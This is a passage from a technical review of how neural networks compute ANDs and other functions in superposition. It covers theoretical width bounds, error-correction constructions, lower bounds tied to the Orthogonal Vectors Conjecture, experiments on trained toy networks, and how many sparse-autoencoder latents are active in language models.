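Theorem 8 covers circuits with m features at each step and a depth L that may grow as any fixed power of m. It shows that a network of width Õ(m^(2/3)·s²) and depth 2L, alternating AND layers with correction layers, can emulate such a circuit on all but a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs. An input is allowed only if at most s features are active at every step. A circuit whose ANDs produce more and more true outputs would exceed this limit even on a very sparse input.

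Solving for m gives a circuit width of up to d^(3/2)/s³, ignoring logarithmic factors. This exceeds the network's width d only if s < d^(1/6).

The conditions in the appendix give a similar result. A correction layer must tolerate the error of s/√d that an AND layer leaves, and substituting that error into the tolerance from Theorem 21 gives m up to d^(3/2)/s^(5/2). Lemma 22 allows a larger error.

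| Condition | Largest m | m exceeds d only if | Limit on s at d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 8 | d^(3/2)/s³ | s < d^(1/6) | 10 |
| Tolerance stated in Theorem 21 | d^(3/2)/s^(5/2) | s < d^(1/5) | 16 |
| Tolerance from Lemma 22 | d^(3/2)/s^(3/2) | s < d^(1/3) | 100 |

The three versions of the limit all scale as d^(3/2) and differ only in how they depend on s, but that difference changes the limit tenfold. At ordinary widths, even the most generous version allows few active features once the noise has to stay within the margin of ⅓. With d = 10,000, m = 20,000 and s = 4, each feature has 50 neurons and each neuron serves 100 features. If we ignore logarithms and constants, an AND layer then leaves an error of 0.04, which becomes noise of about 0.4 in each neuron of the correction layer. This exceeds ⅓, and about 40% of the neurons would round to the wrong number. At a width of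 1,000,000, still with twice as many features as neurons, the noise falls to 0.13 and fewer than 1% of neurons would round wrongly. The logarithms and constants could shift these figures a good deal in either direction.

Theorem 8 is also less well supported than the single-layer results. Its proof is a short sketch that describes the alternation of layers but doesn't derive the factor s². The correction lemma it cites allows s to grow only as fast as a power of log m. Shi and colleagues classify the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The appendix contains unfinished passages, including a sentence about the norm-balancer that breaks off and a note to check whether a bound is correct. The d^(3/2) rate seems plausible because it follows from the separate conditions, but how the rate depends on s is much less certain.

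It is also unclear whether trained networks correct errors in this way. Hänni and colleagues see weak evidence for error correction in the "plateaus" of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. These are regions around its activations where small changes barely affect the output. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) look for feature-specific error correction. A network that computes in superposition has to remove interference while keeping the signal, so disturbing its activations along a feature direction should affect it more than disturbing them along other directions. They concede that nobody can confirm or rule out this property without knowing the true features.

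### Many small circuits in one network

In Theorem 8, any feature can interact with any other. Another approach is to pack many small circuits into one network and keep them independent. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests such a construction, which the same group had earlier worked out in theory. It embeds T small circuits, each with w neurons per layer, in a large network with d neurons per layer, where Tw is greater than d. Only z of the small circuits are active on any one input, and all neurons in the others should be at 0.

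The number of active circuits, z, differs from the number of active features, s, because an active circuit can have up to w nonzero values at each layer. This means z active circuits can have as many as zw active features, so five active circuits of width 4 might have 20. Calculating z from s requires knowing which features belong to the same circuit, since 100 active features could come from 100 circuits with one each or from five with 20 each.

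Each small neuron gets S copies in the large layer, and a readout averages them. The copies are placed so that no two small neurons share more than one large neuron. After the first layer, the active circuits cause an error of about √(zw/d) in the inactive ones, which is ordinary storage interference from zw active features.

A larger error appears from the second layer onward. The weights of an inactive circuit remain in the network even when its neurons should be at 0. They process whatever has leaked in, and some of the result leaks back into the active circuits. All of the roughly T inactive circuits contribute to this, so the error in an active circuit becomes

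√(Tw/d) × √(zw/d) = (w/d)·√(zT).

The first factor is greater than 1 whenever the small circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, so the returning error is larger than the original leak. An experiment with only one computational layer can't reveal this returning error.

Without a countermeasure, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Tw/d) at every layer. The construction prevents this by requiring an inactive circuit to output exactly 0 when its inputs are small. Most large neurons then stay off, so noise can pass only through neurons that active circuits are using. Under this assumption, errors in inactive circuits don't accumulate, and the squared error in active circuits grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

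Keeping the typical error below 1 gives a limit on the number of active circuits:

z < d²/(Tw²).

The number of circuits that fit, T, thus falls as 1/z. A guarantee for every input is more demanding. There are roughly T^z possible sets of active circuits, and the worst of that many random errors is about √(2z ln T) times the typical one. Leaving out constants, this gives

z < d/(w·√(T ln T)),

and T now falls as 1/z². One factor of z comes from the noise that the active circuits produce, and the other from the number of sets that the guarantee has to cover. Take T = d/w, the point where superposition begins. The typical-error formula allows z up to about d/w there, which means every circuit could be on, while the worst-case formula allows only about √(d/(w ln T)).

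For small fixed z and w, T can be close to d², well above the d^(3/2) of Theorem 8. By a rough calculation, much of the gap comes from the number of neurons each feature uses. With S neurons per feature, a large neuron is used by mS/d features, and their errors of √(s/d) add up to √(msS)/d. Keeping this below 1 allows m up to d²/(sS). The correction layer uses S = √(d/s), which gives d^(3/2)/√s even before adding the extra error from an AND layer. If S only has to be somewhat larger than s, the limit is near d²/s². But when S is small, a single shared neuron changes a readout by a larger amount, 1/S.

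### A hand-built test

*Rotations in Superposition* sets the weights of such a network by hand, with 557 circuits of width 4 in layers of 1,000 neurons. Each small neuron has six copies, and each large neuron serves an average of 2.2 small neurons per copy, or about 13 in all. Each circuit rotates its own two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle five times if an on-off value is 1. A plain rotation would fail because it leaves small noise the same size instead of reducing it to 0. Two of the four neurons in each circuit therefore only remove noise from the on-off value, using a step function like the one in the correction layer.

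The input vectors have length 1, and an error of 1 or more means that a circuit does no better than guessing the mean. By this standard, the network handles only a few rotations:

| Active circuits (z) | Rotations the average circuit gets better than guessing | Rotations every circuit gets better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

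For these sizes, the typical-error formula would allow about 112 active circuits and the worst-case formula about 4, before any allowance for depth. The worst-case formula comes much closer to the result. Both formulas rely on the assumption that inactive circuits stay off, which fails once the noise is large enough to pass an inactive circuit's step function. That circuit then starts to switch on, which opens more neurons to noise and switches on further circuits. *Rotations in Superposition* calls this chain reaction a "seizure". The predictions are mostly good while the errors are small and increasingly too optimistic afterward.

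According to a reply in the discussion of the post, the construction works reliably when T·(w/d)² is below 0.004. For circuits of width 4 in a network of 1,000 neurons, that means fewer than 250 circuits. That many would fit without sharing any neurons, so the reliable range includes no superposition. If the same threshold held for a network of 10,000 neurons, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. The experiment used networks small enough to run on a laptop, so it couldn't check this.

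A reader suggested recording at the start which circuits are active and copying this information from layer to layer, which would stop the chain reaction. This would work for the rotations, where the active circuits never change. In a language model, the circuits needed in later layers probably depend on what earlier layers compute, so the network would have to compute the on-off values as it goes, and they would be noisy. More active error correction might also keep the computation stable for longer, but according to the post, many more independent circuits probably wouldn't fit.

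With one active circuit, at most 24 of the 1,000 neurons in this design should be on, whereas about 20% of GPT-2's neurons are active at a time. This mismatch doesn't rule out the mechanism, because active neurons can block noise too. The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat above 1, where both neurons are on, as well as below 0.

Language models store a great many facts, and *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that they may do so with far fewer independent circuits. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so a model could use one circuit for everything that leads to "Paris". This is speculative, but if it is right, many active features can belong to a few active circuits. Using a measured count of active features in place of z would then make the limit look much tighter than it is.

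## Exact constructions, lower bounds and dense inputs

The constructions above all leave some error in their readouts, and most of the limits on s come from the need to keep that error small. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes a circuit that removes the error after each layer. It computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs with about √m′·log m′ neurons, on inputs with at most two active features. The paper also proves that no network can do this with many fewer neurons. But that proof limits the number of ANDs, not the number of active features, and what happens on dense inputs is mostly open.

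### Channels and thresholds

In the targeted AND of Hänni and colleagues, each chosen pair gets its own random set of neurons. Adler and Shavit do the same with much smaller sets, of about log m′ neurons instead of √(d/s), and call each set an output channel. (They report that later work found this pattern in small trained networks.) Each feature also has a code, a random set of about log m′ neurons that are on when the feature is on. A layer then works as follows:

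1. It estimates every feature by averaging the neurons in the feature's code.
2. It adds each estimate to the channels of the pairs that the feature belongs to. With the usual bias of −1, each channel's neurons then output roughly the AND of its pair.
3. It averages each channel to get a reading of the AND.
4. It writes each reading to a new random code, which represents that AND as a feature for the next layer.
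5. It applies a threshold to every neuron.

The threshold takes two ReLU steps. The first computes y = ReLU(x − ¼) and the second 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Values up to ¼ become exactly 0, and values of ¾ or more become exactly 1. If the noise in every neuron stays below ¼, the next layer receives the same activations as it would without noise, so the circuit can have any number of layers. The neuron values are exact, but a linear readout of one AND still picks up about 1/log m′ from every active feature that shares a neuron with it.

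The required width follows from the noise in step 2. Each neuron belongs to about m′·log m′/d channels. An inactive feature shares a neuron with a given active one with probability of about log²m′/d, and its estimate is then about 1/log m′ instead of 0. Multiplying the three gives noise of about

m′·log²m′/d²

in each neuron, which stays below a constant if d is about √m′·log m′. For 32,768 ANDs and natural logarithms, that is about 1,900 neurons, times a constant that the paper doesn't specify.

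This version works only if no feature belongs to more than about m′^(1/4) of the pairs, or 13 in this example. Two active features that belong to more pairs than that write to so many neurons that they overlap by chance on more than log m′ of them, the size of a whole channel. Adler and Shavit therefore give each heavily used feature a single random set of neurons, as in Theorem 1 of Hänni and colleagues. These sets fit because a list of m′ pairs can't contain many such features.

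Pairs with one heavily used and one lightly used feature are the hardest. Some features may belong to more than √m′ pairs (181 in this example), and each of these heavily used features writes to a fixed fraction of the neurons in this part of the circuit. Two of them active together would cause too much interference, so a cutoff neuron detects when two are on and sets all the mixed ANDs to 0. This gives the right output as long as only two features are active, because both are then heavily used and no mixed AND can be true.

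### Where the factor 2^s comes from

The cutoff can fail when three features are active. If two very heavily used features are active along with a lightly used one, the lightly used feature may form a true AND with each of them, and the cutoff neuron erases both ANDs. Adler and Shavit say that most other parts of the circuit work for any constant number of active features.

Their appendix sketches a remedy that runs many copies of the circuit, so that any two active features are the only active ones in some copy. The copies come in pairs, and each feature is assigned at random to one copy in each pair. Suppose "country", "starts with C" and "noun" are active. The AND of the first two needs a copy that contains both of them but not "noun". Each pair includes such a copy with probability ¼, because "starts with C" must land in the same copy as "country", and "noun" must land in the other. Any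 copy with three or more active features switches off. The circuit adds up the outputs of the remaining copies and caps the total at 1.

With s features on, s − 1 of them have to land on the correct side, which happens with probability 1/2^(s−1). The circuit therefore needs about 2^(s−1) attempts for one set of active features, and more to cover every set. The number of sets is roughly m^s, and its logarithm contributes a further factor of s·log m. The width grows by a factor of order

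s·2^s·log m.

Adler and Shavit write v for s. The last column below shows how many ANDs there must be before the circuit has fewer neurons than ANDs, if there are as many features as ANDs and all unknown constants are 1.

| s | s·2^s | Factor for m = 32,768 | ANDs needed for any saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 83 | any number (no copies needed) |
| 5 | 160 | 1,700 | 7 billion |
| 10 | 10,240 | 106,000 | 10¹⁴ |
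| 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |

The factor is actually 1 at s = 2, because the original circuit already works there. By s = 10 the method is useless at any realistic size. Adler and Shavit state that the method computes in superposition only while s is at most of order log m′, and they list the exponential growth among the paper's limitations.

These figures apply to one way of separating pairs, and the paper doesn't show that dense inputs require it. A small change, which Adler and Shavit don't consider, seems to remove the exponential growth in s. The copies would come in groups of s instead of two, and each feature would go at random into one copy of each group. Two given features land in the same copy with probability 1/s, and the other s − 2 active features all land elsewhere with probability at least 1/e, or 0.37. The same counting then gives about e·s³·log m copies. That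 is no better at s = 5, but at s = 50 the number multiplying log m falls from 56 quadrillion to 340,000. Any gap in the original sketch would also affect this variant, and Adler and Shavit say only that distributing the features among the copies without too much noise needs some care.

Copies may be unnecessary if no feature is heavily used. If each feature belongs to one pair, every active feature adds its own share of noise, so for random sets of active features, a rough calculation has the width growing only as √s, or fivefold between s = 2 and s = 50. A guarantee for every input requires at least about s neurons per channel, as it did in the single layer of shared neurons.

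Guarantees are also harder to check on denser inputs. Adler and Shavit test each random draw on every pair of active features and redraw if any test fails. For 32,768 features, that takes 537 million tests at s = 2, but testing every set of ten active features would require about 4 × 10³⁸.

### A lower bound from counting

The lower bound starts from the number of different tasks that one network design might have to perform. Take a fixed list of m′ ANDs and suppose that the network must be able to deliver them in any order, with only its weights changing. There are m′! orders, and each needs different weights. Since B bits can describe at most 2^B settings of the weights, B must be at least log₂(m′!), which grows as m′·log m′. For 32,768 ANDs this is about 444,000 bits. A layer with d inputs and d neurons has d² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, d has to be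 at least of order

√(m′·log m′).

The exact construction is wider than this by a factor of only √(log m′), or about 3 in the example, again ignoring constants.

The proof uses m′ inputs, one for each pair on the list, with that pair's two features on and all others off. These inputs are enough to distinguish all the orders. A network that must also handle denser inputs needs at least as many neurons, but the bound is the same for s = 2 and s = 200, so it doesn't limit how many features can be active.

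It does limit the number of ANDs a layer can compute to the order of d²/log d, while the number of features a layer can store may be exponential in d. The limit is high at realistic sizes. A square matrix for 14,336 neurons with 16 bits per weight holds 3.3 billion bits, enough by this count for about 130 million ANDs.

The bound grows at the same rate even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the test inputs, provided that fraction is below half, because the proof can be restricted to orders that differ on many inputs. Dropping the requirement of a fixed order weakens the bound more when errors are allowed. Adler and Shavit then prove only that the number of bits grows as m′, without the logarithm, for error rates below ⅛.

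Adler and Shavit acknowledge that the universal-AND layer in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* uses fewer neurons than their bound allows. The two results are compatible because that task doesn't count the readout weights, which store the information about individual pairs. Depth also matters because a narrow network with many layers can have as many weights as a wide one with few, and Shi and colleagues state the result for networks of fixed depth.

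The bound applies to a design that must work for every order, so a particular list with a lot of structure might need far fewer bits. Adler and Shavit suggest that the bound could extend to language models if training on differently shuffled versions of a text always produced different functions, but they don't try to prove this.

### Dense inputs and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture

Adler and Shavit also mention a result about inputs with no sparsity. It depends on an unproven conjecture about a search problem. Given N vectors of 0s and 1s, the problem is to decide whether any two are orthogonal, meaning no position has a 1 in both. For example, 1010 and 0100 are orthogonal, but 1010 and 0011 are not. The obvious method compares every pair of vectors, which takes about N² comparisons.

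Under the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, no algorithm is substantially faster in general. The version in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* (Williams, 2024) is that for every δ > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in N^(2−δ) time for vectors of length c·log N. Faster algorithms exist for any fixed c, but their speedup shrinks as c grows.

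The conjecture is connected to ANDs because x and y are orthogonal exactly when xᵢ AND yᵢ is 0 for every i. Adler and Shavit, citing a personal communication from Williams, state that the conjecture would be false if a single layer could compute m′ pairwise ANDs with o(m′/log m′) neurons and no limit on the number of active features. Here o(m′/log m′) means that the number of neurons grows more slowly than m′/log m′, so even slight superposition would be enough to refute the conjecture.

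They don't give the proof, but the methods in Williams's paper suggest how it would work. Each neuron's input is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y. If the weights have limited precision, the number of values this sum can take is at most polynomial in m′. A layer of d neurons then has at most 2^(O(d·log m′)) possible states, which is 2^(o(m′)) for the width in question. For each state in which every AND is 0, an algorithm can sort the parts from all the x's and y's and look for an x part and a y part that add up to that state. This takes about N·log N steps instead of N². With vectors of length c·log N, there are few enough states that the total time stays close to N, which would refute the conjecture.

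The algorithm also has to find the layer's weights, but Williams shows for a closely related problem that finding a good solution for short vectors and reusing it on blocks of longer ones is enough. The argument fails for two layers because the second layer's inputs no longer split into a part from x and a part from y.

This is only as strong as the conjecture, which may have lost its best-known support. Williams notes that the conjecture follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that some logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed that their AI systems had disproved the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would make the strong version false too. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that researchers had not yet independently verified the proofs.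 According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, OpenAI says it checked its proof in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

Even if those claims hold up, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture could still be true, because it follows from the strong hypothesis but doesn't imply it. Kane and Williams (2017), in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture for Branching Programs and Formulas*, proved it for two restricted models of computation, but not for algorithms in general. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives a similar barrier from a new assumption, but for longer vectors, up to about (log N)² or slightly more in length. By the counting argument above, this barrier could only rule out layers that compress m′ dense ANDs into fewer than about √m′ neurons. Williams was already somewhat skeptical in 2024, after computer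 searches on very short vectors found unexpectedly compact ways to represent which pairs are orthogonal.

### Between two active features and all of them

If no two ANDs share a feature and all the features can be on at once, linear readouts with errors below ½ need at least one neuron per AND, however many layers come before them. This bound does not depend on the conjecture, which matters only for nonlinear readouts. Suppose two such ANDs are read from a single neuron, with weights that make the two readouts always add up to the same constant. The true values add up to 0 when neither AND is true and to 2 when both are. If each readout were off by less than ½, the constant would have to be less than 1 away from both 0 and 2, which is impossible. The same reasoning works for any weights and for any number of ANDs greater than the number of neurons.

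Both results are much weaker for intermediate s. If inputs use only s/2 pairs from a long list of separate pairs, they never have more than s features on, but any combination of those features can occur, so the layer can't rely on sparsity within those pairs. Linear readouts then need at least s/2 neurons. For other readouts in a single layer, the conjecture requires a width of roughly s/log s. These bounds only exclude s above about 2d for linear readouts and about d·log d for the others, while interference in storage already limits linear readouts to s < d/(8 ln m) on typical inputs.

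The constructions work only for s far below the storage limit. Adler and Shavit's exact circuit handles s up to about log m′, and the single layer of Hänni and colleagues handles s up to at most about √d on typical inputs. None of these lower bounds rules out a circuit that handles s between those values and the storage limit.

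## What trained toy networks do as inputs become denser

The limits above apply to weights that someone designed or drew at random. Gradient descent might find weights that tolerate more active features, or it might not find any way for features to share neurons. Several groups have studied this in networks small enough to inspect, where each feature has its own input and the experimenter decides how many are on. In most of these networks, features share neurons when few are on, but only two of the experiments made the inputs denser on purpose.

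### Training on every pair

Newgas trained a single layer of ReLU neurons, followed by a linear readout, on universal AND. The standard setting had m = 100 features, of which exactly s = 3 were on, and d = 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs of features. Other runs used between 20 and 10,000 neurons and up to 50 active features.

With three features on, 3 pairs are true ANDs, 291 have one feature on and 4,656 have neither. A network that always answered 0 would be correct on about 99.9% of pairs, so Newgas weighted the squared errors to make the three groups count equally. One true AND then counts as much as 97 pairs with one feature on. Newgas also used weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

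In the trained layer, each neuron reads all 100 features, and its weights cluster around two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. The random-subset design of Hänni and colleagues also uses two values, but one of them is 0, so most features don't affect a given neuron. Newgas calls the trained circuit dense, referring to its weights rather than its inputs, because every neuron contributes to the readout of every pair.

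This remained true when the layer had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Weight decay probably encourages it, because it penalizes many small weights less than a few large ones.

### How the dense layer computes one AND

For any pair of features, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights on the two features. The table shows the outputs of each class for a bias of 0.05 when no other feature is on.

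| Class | Weights on the pair | Share of neurons | Neither on | First on | Second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the readout. It averages the neurons in each class, adds the averages for A and C, subtracts those for B1 and B2, and multiplies by 4. The result is exactly the AND. (The paper prints the share of class C as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of positive weights. It should be (1 − p)², or the four shares don't add up to 1.)

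If only the first feature is on, A and B1 neurons receive the same input from the pair, and so do B2 and C neurons. In each case, the readout adds one class and subtracts the other, so they cancel. If both features are on, the pair contributes 0.2 to class A, −0.5 to class C and −0.15 to each of the B classes. These inputs would also cancel if the neurons were linear, since 0.2 − 0.5 is twice −0.15. The ReLU prevents this by setting the negative totals to 0, and the remainder is the AND. Hänni and colleagues' layer of random Gaussian weights gets its signal from the bend in the ReLU in the same way.

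Different readout weights on the same four classes give any other function of the two features, including XOR, though XOR needs larger weights than reading a single feature does.

Other active features add interference to every neuron. The average weight is close to 0, so this interference makes a neuron's input vary but doesn't change its average much. Because the weights look random, the variation is about the same in all four classes, and the cancellation still holds on average. The readout for a pair with one feature on therefore averages 0, however many other features are on.

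The cost is noise. As in the Gaussian layer, more active features weaken the signal and make the neurons' outputs vary more. Newgas arrives at a variance of order s²/d, which means a typical error of order

s/√d.

This is the same rate as for the random-subset and Gaussian designs.

### Dense weights against random subsets

Newgas compares this variance with that of the random-subset design, using the connection probability from Theorem 1, log²m/√d. The dense circuit does better when s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. This condition explains little at the sizes Newgas trained, because for m = 100 and d = 1,000 it would require s below 1.5 (using natural logarithms).

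It also depends on the theorem's impractical connection probability. If that probability is 1/(2s) instead, the noise of the random subsets grows at the same rate as the dense circuit's. The more important difference is in the average reading, which comparing variances leaves out. The table below gives rough calculations, not measurements, for a pair with one feature on and d = 1,000. They use the typical weights above and scale the dense readout to average 1 when both features are on.

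| s | Random subsets: average reading | Random subsets: spread | Dense: average reading | Dense: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.39 |

The correct reading is 0 in every row. The spread (one standard deviation) is similar in the two designs by s = 10, but the dense circuit has no constant false reading.

It does worse on pairs with neither feature on, where its spread is a little over twice that of the random subsets. In the standard setting, those pairs make up 94% of all pairs but only a third of Newgas's loss. A different circuit might do better under a loss that counted every pair equally, or if every false AND caused errors in a later layer.

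None of this establishes how the error of the trained networks grows with s. The √d rate for trained networks is derived from the weights that training found. Newgas's earlier forum post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, leaves open whether the measured loss follows the variance formula.

### From three active features to fifty

The dense circuit starts to give way at about s = 10, particularly when the layer has no more neurons than features, and Newgas reports two outcomes.

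In some networks the readout becomes roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂), a weighted sum. Its value is 0.4 with one feature on and 0.8 with both. The coefficient follows from the loss. If the three groups of pairs count equally and there is no constant term, 0.4 gives the smallest squared error of any multiple of x₁ + x₂. Such a network no longer computes the AND, only the best approximation available without a nonlinear step.

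In other networks, the first layer's weights stay at their random initial values and only the readout learns. The readout can still recover ANDs from these random weights. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the loss was worse by just a constant factor.

When 50 of the 100 features are on, the weights of a trained network with 100 neurons no longer cluster around two values, and the neurons with negative weights on both features of a pair no longer help to read that pair's AND.

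The change at s = 10 is consistent with the √d rate, though there are few observations. With 100 neurons, s/√d is exactly 1 at that point. With three active features and 20 neurons, it is 0.67, and the two-valued weights still appeared. But Newgas didn't run a full sweep over s and d, and the switch also depends on the loss. Training minimizes an average error, so a network may keep the dense circuit long after its worst readouts have passed ½, or drop it earlier because a plain sum has a lower average error.

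Newgas also trained networks on inputs with a mix of values of s. The weights then fell less neatly into two values, presumably because the best weights depend on the density. Real inputs would also vary in density, so the clean two-valued pattern may be specific to the toy setting.

### Training on a chosen list of ANDs

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) gave their networks a different task. The network has one output, which should be 1 if any AND on a fixed list is true but doesn't have to indicate which one. In their main example, 16 features form eight pairs, the hidden layer has 16 neurons, and between two and six features are on.

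The trained networks use the output channels that Adler and Shavit had proposed in theory. The two features of a pair have nearly identical weights on the neurons that push the output up, and these weights are positive on a small set of those neurons. One pair shares six neurons in this way and another shares four, and the two sets overlap. Neurons that push the output down give the two features of a pair weights of opposite sign, so they respond when only one of the two is on. With eight pairs and 16 neurons, overlap wasn't necessary, so shared neurons in a trained network don't prove that the network had too few neurons.

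To find where this breaks down, Adler and colleagues moved to ANDs of four features. They used 32 features, with four to six active at once, and layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and increased the number of ANDs from 2 to 64. Errors began when there were about as many ANDs as neurons.

Adler and colleagues explain this with a packing argument. An AND seems to need about two neurons that push the output up and have positive weights on all four of its features. Only about half the neurons push the output up, and only about half of their weights are positive. For d neurons, m features and k ANDs, that leaves room for about dm/(16k) such neurons per AND, which equals 2 when d, m and k are all 32. They say that these networks therefore don't really achieve superposition. They add that networks trained on smaller ANDs can handle much longer lists, but give no figures.

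This limit concerns the number of ANDs. Adler and colleagues never varied the number of active features on its own. One experiment used denser inputs, with 8 to 10 of 32 features active, but the network also had several outputs. With 16 ANDs divided between two outputs and 32 neurons, it got both outputs right on 97.3% of test inputs. With 24 ANDs and three outputs, it got all three right on 95.1%, and with 32 ANDs and four outputs, the error rate was around a third. The density stayed the same throughout, so the decline again reflects the number of ANDs.

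Another of their networks received much denser inputs. Each of its 16 features was on with probability 0.75, so an average input had 12 features on. The task was to check that each of eight pairs had at least one feature on. The network detected pairs with both features off, and any such pair pushed the output down, so it didn't need to compute eight ORs and combine them. It was computing ANDs of absences, and only four features were absent on average.

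The formula may have contributed to this as much as the density did, since both differed from the other experiments. But the result shows that a feature that is nearly always on need not count toward the limit on s. A network can treat "on" as the default, absorb it into the bias, and compute with the cases where the feature is off.

### The dispute over compressed ReLU functions

Other work replaces ANDs with a simpler function. The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them 0, and must return the ReLU of each using only 50 neurons. The obvious solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. Braun et al. introduced this task in 2025, and their network had a lower error than the obvious solution, apparently by computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

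*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traces the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network of Braun et al. writes the features into a larger space along slightly overlapping directions, and a connection that bypasses the neurons carries them to the output. Because the directions overlap, a small amount of each feature leaks into the others. In effect the network was learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of these small overlaps, and its advantage came from the extra linear term.

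Without M, the network did no better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A larger M gave a larger advantage, up to a point. A network trained with M lost its advantage immediately when training continued without M, so M did more than help with training. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network uses M, and weights they built by hand from M recovered only part of the advantage.

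This study varied how often each of the 100 features was on. When the probability was 0.05 or less, so that at most about five were on at once on average, the trained networks spread their weights over all the features. At 0.2 or more, with an average of at least 20 on, they gave 50 features a neuron each and produced a roughly constant positive output for the rest by adding up contributions from whichever features were on. Networks trained on dense inputs thus didn't share neurons between functions. But the sharing on sparse inputs came from the leak, so this change doesn't show where computation in superposition reaches its limit.

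In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the leak and changed the loss from the squared error to the fourth power of the error. Under the new loss, an error of 1 counts as much as 16 errors of ½, instead of 4, so ignoring half the features is penalized very heavily. The network then computed all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution without sharing. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

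Every tested exponent above 2 spread the errors evenly, while squared error again gave the obvious solution. The fourth power is closer than the square to the theorems' standard, which depends only on the largest error. So whether a network shares neurons can depend on how training measures error, even when input density stays the same. Newgas's networks shared neurons under squared error, so the exponent doesn't determine this for every task.

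The network also shrinks its outputs to about 81% of the correct value, which reduces the interference that an active feature causes in inactive ones. How well this would work on denser inputs is unknown. In their main experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the input density fixed at an average of two active features per input, with five or more active in only about 5% of inputs.

### How far these networks are from language models

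| Experiment | Features | Neurons | Features on | Density varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newgas | 100 | 20 to 10,000 | 3, up to 50 in some runs | Yes, without a full sweep |
| Adler and colleagues, pairs | 16 | 16 | 2 to 6 | No |
| Adler and colleagues, fours | 32 | 16 to 64 | 4 to 6 | No |
| Bhagat and colleagues | 100 | 50 | 1 to 20 or more on average | Yes |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | 100 | 50 | 2 on average | No |

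All of these networks have a single hidden layer, so errors that first appear in the second layer can't arise in them, and training doesn't reward a layer for passing clean values to the next. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn anything like an error-correction layer.

The input features also mostly don't share dimensions. In one variant, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compressed the 100 features into 50 dimensions before passing them to the neurons. The errors were still spread over all the features, but much less evenly, and the researchers treat this only as an indication of superposition. They also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, and its errors were again spread over all the features. They don't specify how often each feature was on, but if it was still 2% of the time, about 20 were on at once. They checked only how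 evenly the errors were spread, so the result doesn't establish that the same code works at that density.

Nearly all the experiments choose the active features at random, whereas the features of real text occur in recurring combinations. The closest to an exception is a network that Adler and colleagues trained to detect four adjacent active features in a row of 128. Each input had exactly six active features, always within a stretch of eight. Many of the trained neurons reflected that structure, with runs of four positive weights separated by negative ones, and the network was right on 99% of test inputs. So training can adapt the wiring to features that occur together, which the random constructions never do. But the network had 128 neurons for the 125 possible positions of four adjacent features, so the task did not require superposition.

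Newgas's largest layer has 10,000 neurons, comparable in width to the layers of language models. But it has only 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, so it has about twice as many neurons as pairs. Rare false readings also do far less damage among 4,950 pairs than they would among the 537 million pairs of 32,768 features.

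## How many dictionary latents are active in language models

Experimenters set the number of active features in toy networks, but not in language models. Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model's activations does decide, directly or indirectly, how many latents the SAE can use. Published values of L0, the number of active latents per token, range from about 10 to about 500. Much of that range comes from the trainers' choices, so we can infer little from it about the language models.

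### How each kind of SAE gets its L0

An SAE should reconstruct activations accurately, which is easier with more active latents, but it should also use few of them. SAE types differ in how they limit the number of active latents.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, set the number of active latents (L0) directly. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to 0. The values it keeps are almost always positive, so L0 is almost always k. BatchTopK instead keeps the kB largest values across a batch of B tokens, so k is only an average and some tokens can use more latents than others.

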